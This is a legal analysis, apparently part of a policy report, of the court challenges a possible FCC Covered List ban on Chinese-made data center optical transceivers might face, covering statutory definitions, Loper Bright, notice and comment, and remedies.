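### How far judges defer to the government

Courts have usually sided with the FCC when it acts against Chinese companies on security grounds. In *Huawei v. FCC* (2021), the Fifth Circuit upheld a rule against spending federal telecom subsidies on equipment from companies the agency had designated as security threats. Huawei argued that national security was outside the FCC's authority. The court held that the FCC could reasonably consider national security, with advice from the security agencies, as part of its duty to serve the public interest under the Communications Act.

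In *China Telecom v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to revoke the carrier's permission to operate in the United States. In 2023 the court upheld a similar decision against Pacific Networks, another Chinese-owned carrier, and said it could not "second-guess" the FCC's judgment about the danger of Chinese access to customers' information.

These cases would help the government if a transceiver maker argued that its modules are safe, but less if the dispute were about what Congress allowed. The *Huawei* court relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

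*Loper Bright* left the results of earlier cases in place and still allows judges to respect an agency's expertise on facts. A court could therefore accept that a Chinese module might disrupt a data center but still rule that the Secure Networks Act does not allow the FCC to list it.

### Is a data center transceiver "communications equipment"?

The FCC can list only "communications equipment or service", which 47 U.S.C. 1608 defines as equipment or a service "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", which in practice means broadband. The FCC's broader rule, 47 CFR 1.50001, covers any equipment used in fixed or mobile networks that provide such service, as long as the equipment includes or uses electronic components. The rule also sets the minimum speed for such service at only 200 kilobits per second in either direction.

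A module that connects two switches inside an AI data center carries traffic between the operator's own machines, and no customer gets broadband through it. An opponent would argue that the module fails the statute's test, and perhaps the FCC's looser one too, because a private cluster is not a network that provides broadband. The opponent could add that the FCC's rule gives no effect to the word "essential" in the statute, much as its definition in *Hikvision* gave no effect to "critical".

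The government's best reply is that the law covers kinds of equipment, wherever a buyer installs them. Internet providers cannot run fiber networks without optical transceivers, so this kind of equipment is essential to broadband. Transceivers fit the definition much better than drones, inverters or robots, which use communications networks but do not help to provide them. The definition of advanced robots requires a connection of 200 kilobits per second, the same speed the FCC's rule uses, which suggests that the drafters of that definition had this objection in mind.

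This reply works well for an entry that covers all optical transceivers but badly for one limited to data centers, which is how Reuters's sources described the ban, because the ban would then target the use least related to providing broadband. A 3.2 Tbps threshold would create a similar problem if transceivers that fast were at first bought only for AI clusters.

The government might also argue that a data center running AI services is part of broadband because people reach those services over the internet. A court that rejected "connected to" in *Hikvision* would probably reject this argument too, since the same reasoning would cover the building's power supply and cooling pumps.

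### Can the government list a product by where it is made?

The Secure Networks Act covers equipment "produced or provided by any entity" if the equipment from "such entity" poses an unacceptable risk. Opponents would say these words require a finding about a particular company, because a country does not produce routers or transceivers, and a finding about every factory outside the United States does not single out any company.

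Past practice gives opponents some support, since every entry before December 2025 named a company. The FCC also limited its component rule to named companies, partly because the rule's test requires a producer. Opponents could argue that the statute's test has the same limit.

The government would answer that "any entity" covers every producer. Each foreign-made transceiver has a producer, so a finding about all such transceivers is also a finding about each producer's. The Act requires a "specific determination", which can be specific about a product without naming its makers. Officials could add that a list of company names is easier to evade than a product-wide ban.

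The opponents' reading fits the words better, because "such entity" makes little sense if the risk is the same whoever the producer is. But a judge might hesitate to adopt a reading that would also undo the drone, router, inverter and robot listings. Since *Loper Bright*, the government has to persuade the court that its reading is the best one, whereas previously it could have won by showing that its reading was reasonable.

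Opponents might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. Hikvision and Dahua tried this in 2023, and some court watchers doubted that it would work, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Government Defends FCC Against Dahua, Hikvision Equipment Challenge* (2023). The Secure Equipment Act further weakens the argument, since Congress clearly told the FCC to block new equipment on the list. Opponents would have a stronger argument if they used the doctrine to challenge how the equipment was added to the list.

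Officials could avoid most of this dispute by naming Innolight and Eoptolink.

### Are the reasons specific enough?

Courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, including those without a reasonable explanation. For a Covered List entry, that explanation has to come from the security agencies' determination.

DJI complains that the drone determination "did not mention DJI or analyze any DJI products". That is slightly misleading, because the determination covered the companies in section 1709 of the 2025 defense authorization act, which names DJI. But the published text does not examine DJI's equipment. A transceiver determination would be open to the same complaint if it described what modules in general could do without discussing Innolight's firmware or factories.

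A court may require an agency to explain its conclusions, as a recent case about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies shows. On 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found "no publicly stated rationale" for one of the Pentagon's conclusions, that DJI contributes to China's defense industry (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). The trial judge should not have filled the gap with other information and the government lawyers' arguments, according to DroneLife (2026). But the appeals court left DJI on the list and sent the issue back so that the trial judge could look at the classified record.

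The government would probably defend a transceiver listing in the same way, with a short public explanation and classified evidence for the judge. There is little public evidence against transceivers, so the classified evidence could decide the case. Officials would also have to justify a 3.2 Tbps threshold. They could say that it limits the damage to supply, and courts often let agencies deal with a problem in stages.

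It is less clear whom to sue over the determination itself. The FCC will say that it only did what the determination required, and the interagency body has no public name. A company could try suing the agencies behind the determination in a trial court. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over one agency's opinion because the opinion largely controlled what a second agency could do. The determination seems to qualify too, since the FCC cannot refuse it. The government might reply that a body convened by the White House is not an agency that companies can sue, but that defense would be weaker if each department had also made the finding separately, as they did for routers.

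### Did the public have a right to comment?

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, normally requires notice and comment before an agency adopts a rule. Opponents would argue that a ban on a class of products is in effect a rule. They could add that the FCC does have a decision to make, because it may list only communications equipment that meets the statutory tests, and that manufacturers know more than its staff about where a module is used and what its firmware can do.

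The government would repeat the FCC's view that comments are pointless when the agency has no choice. It could also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. These arguments are strong if the determination clearly falls within the Secure Networks Act. But if it is doubtful that the Secure Networks Act covers transceivers in private data centers, the FCC may have had a choice. *Huawei* and *China Telecom* do not help the government much, because the FCC took written arguments before it acted in both cases.

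A company could also claim a right to be heard under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond before the government forced it to give up wind farm projects it already owned in Oregon. A manufacturer whose new module has never been authorized would find it harder to show that the government had taken anything from it. A foreign company without a presence in the United States may not have this right at all, so an American importer or subsidiary would be a better plaintiff.

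### What a victory would change

A court that found a listing unlawful would normally cancel it, but the government could often replace it quickly. If the agencies lost because their reasons were inadequate, they could write a longer determination and send it to the FCC, which has published such documents within a day. The Pentagon put DJI on a new list in June 2026, with additional reasons, before the appeals court had ruled on its earlier listing. If the court objected to listing by place of production, officials could name the main Chinese manufacturers instead.

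A ruling that data center transceivers are not communications equipment would be harder to overcome, because the agencies could not fix it with a new determination. They would have to ask Congress to change the definition, restrict the modules through the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, or have the commissioners adopt a ban under the Communications Act. The last option would probably mean publishing a proposed rule and asking for comments.
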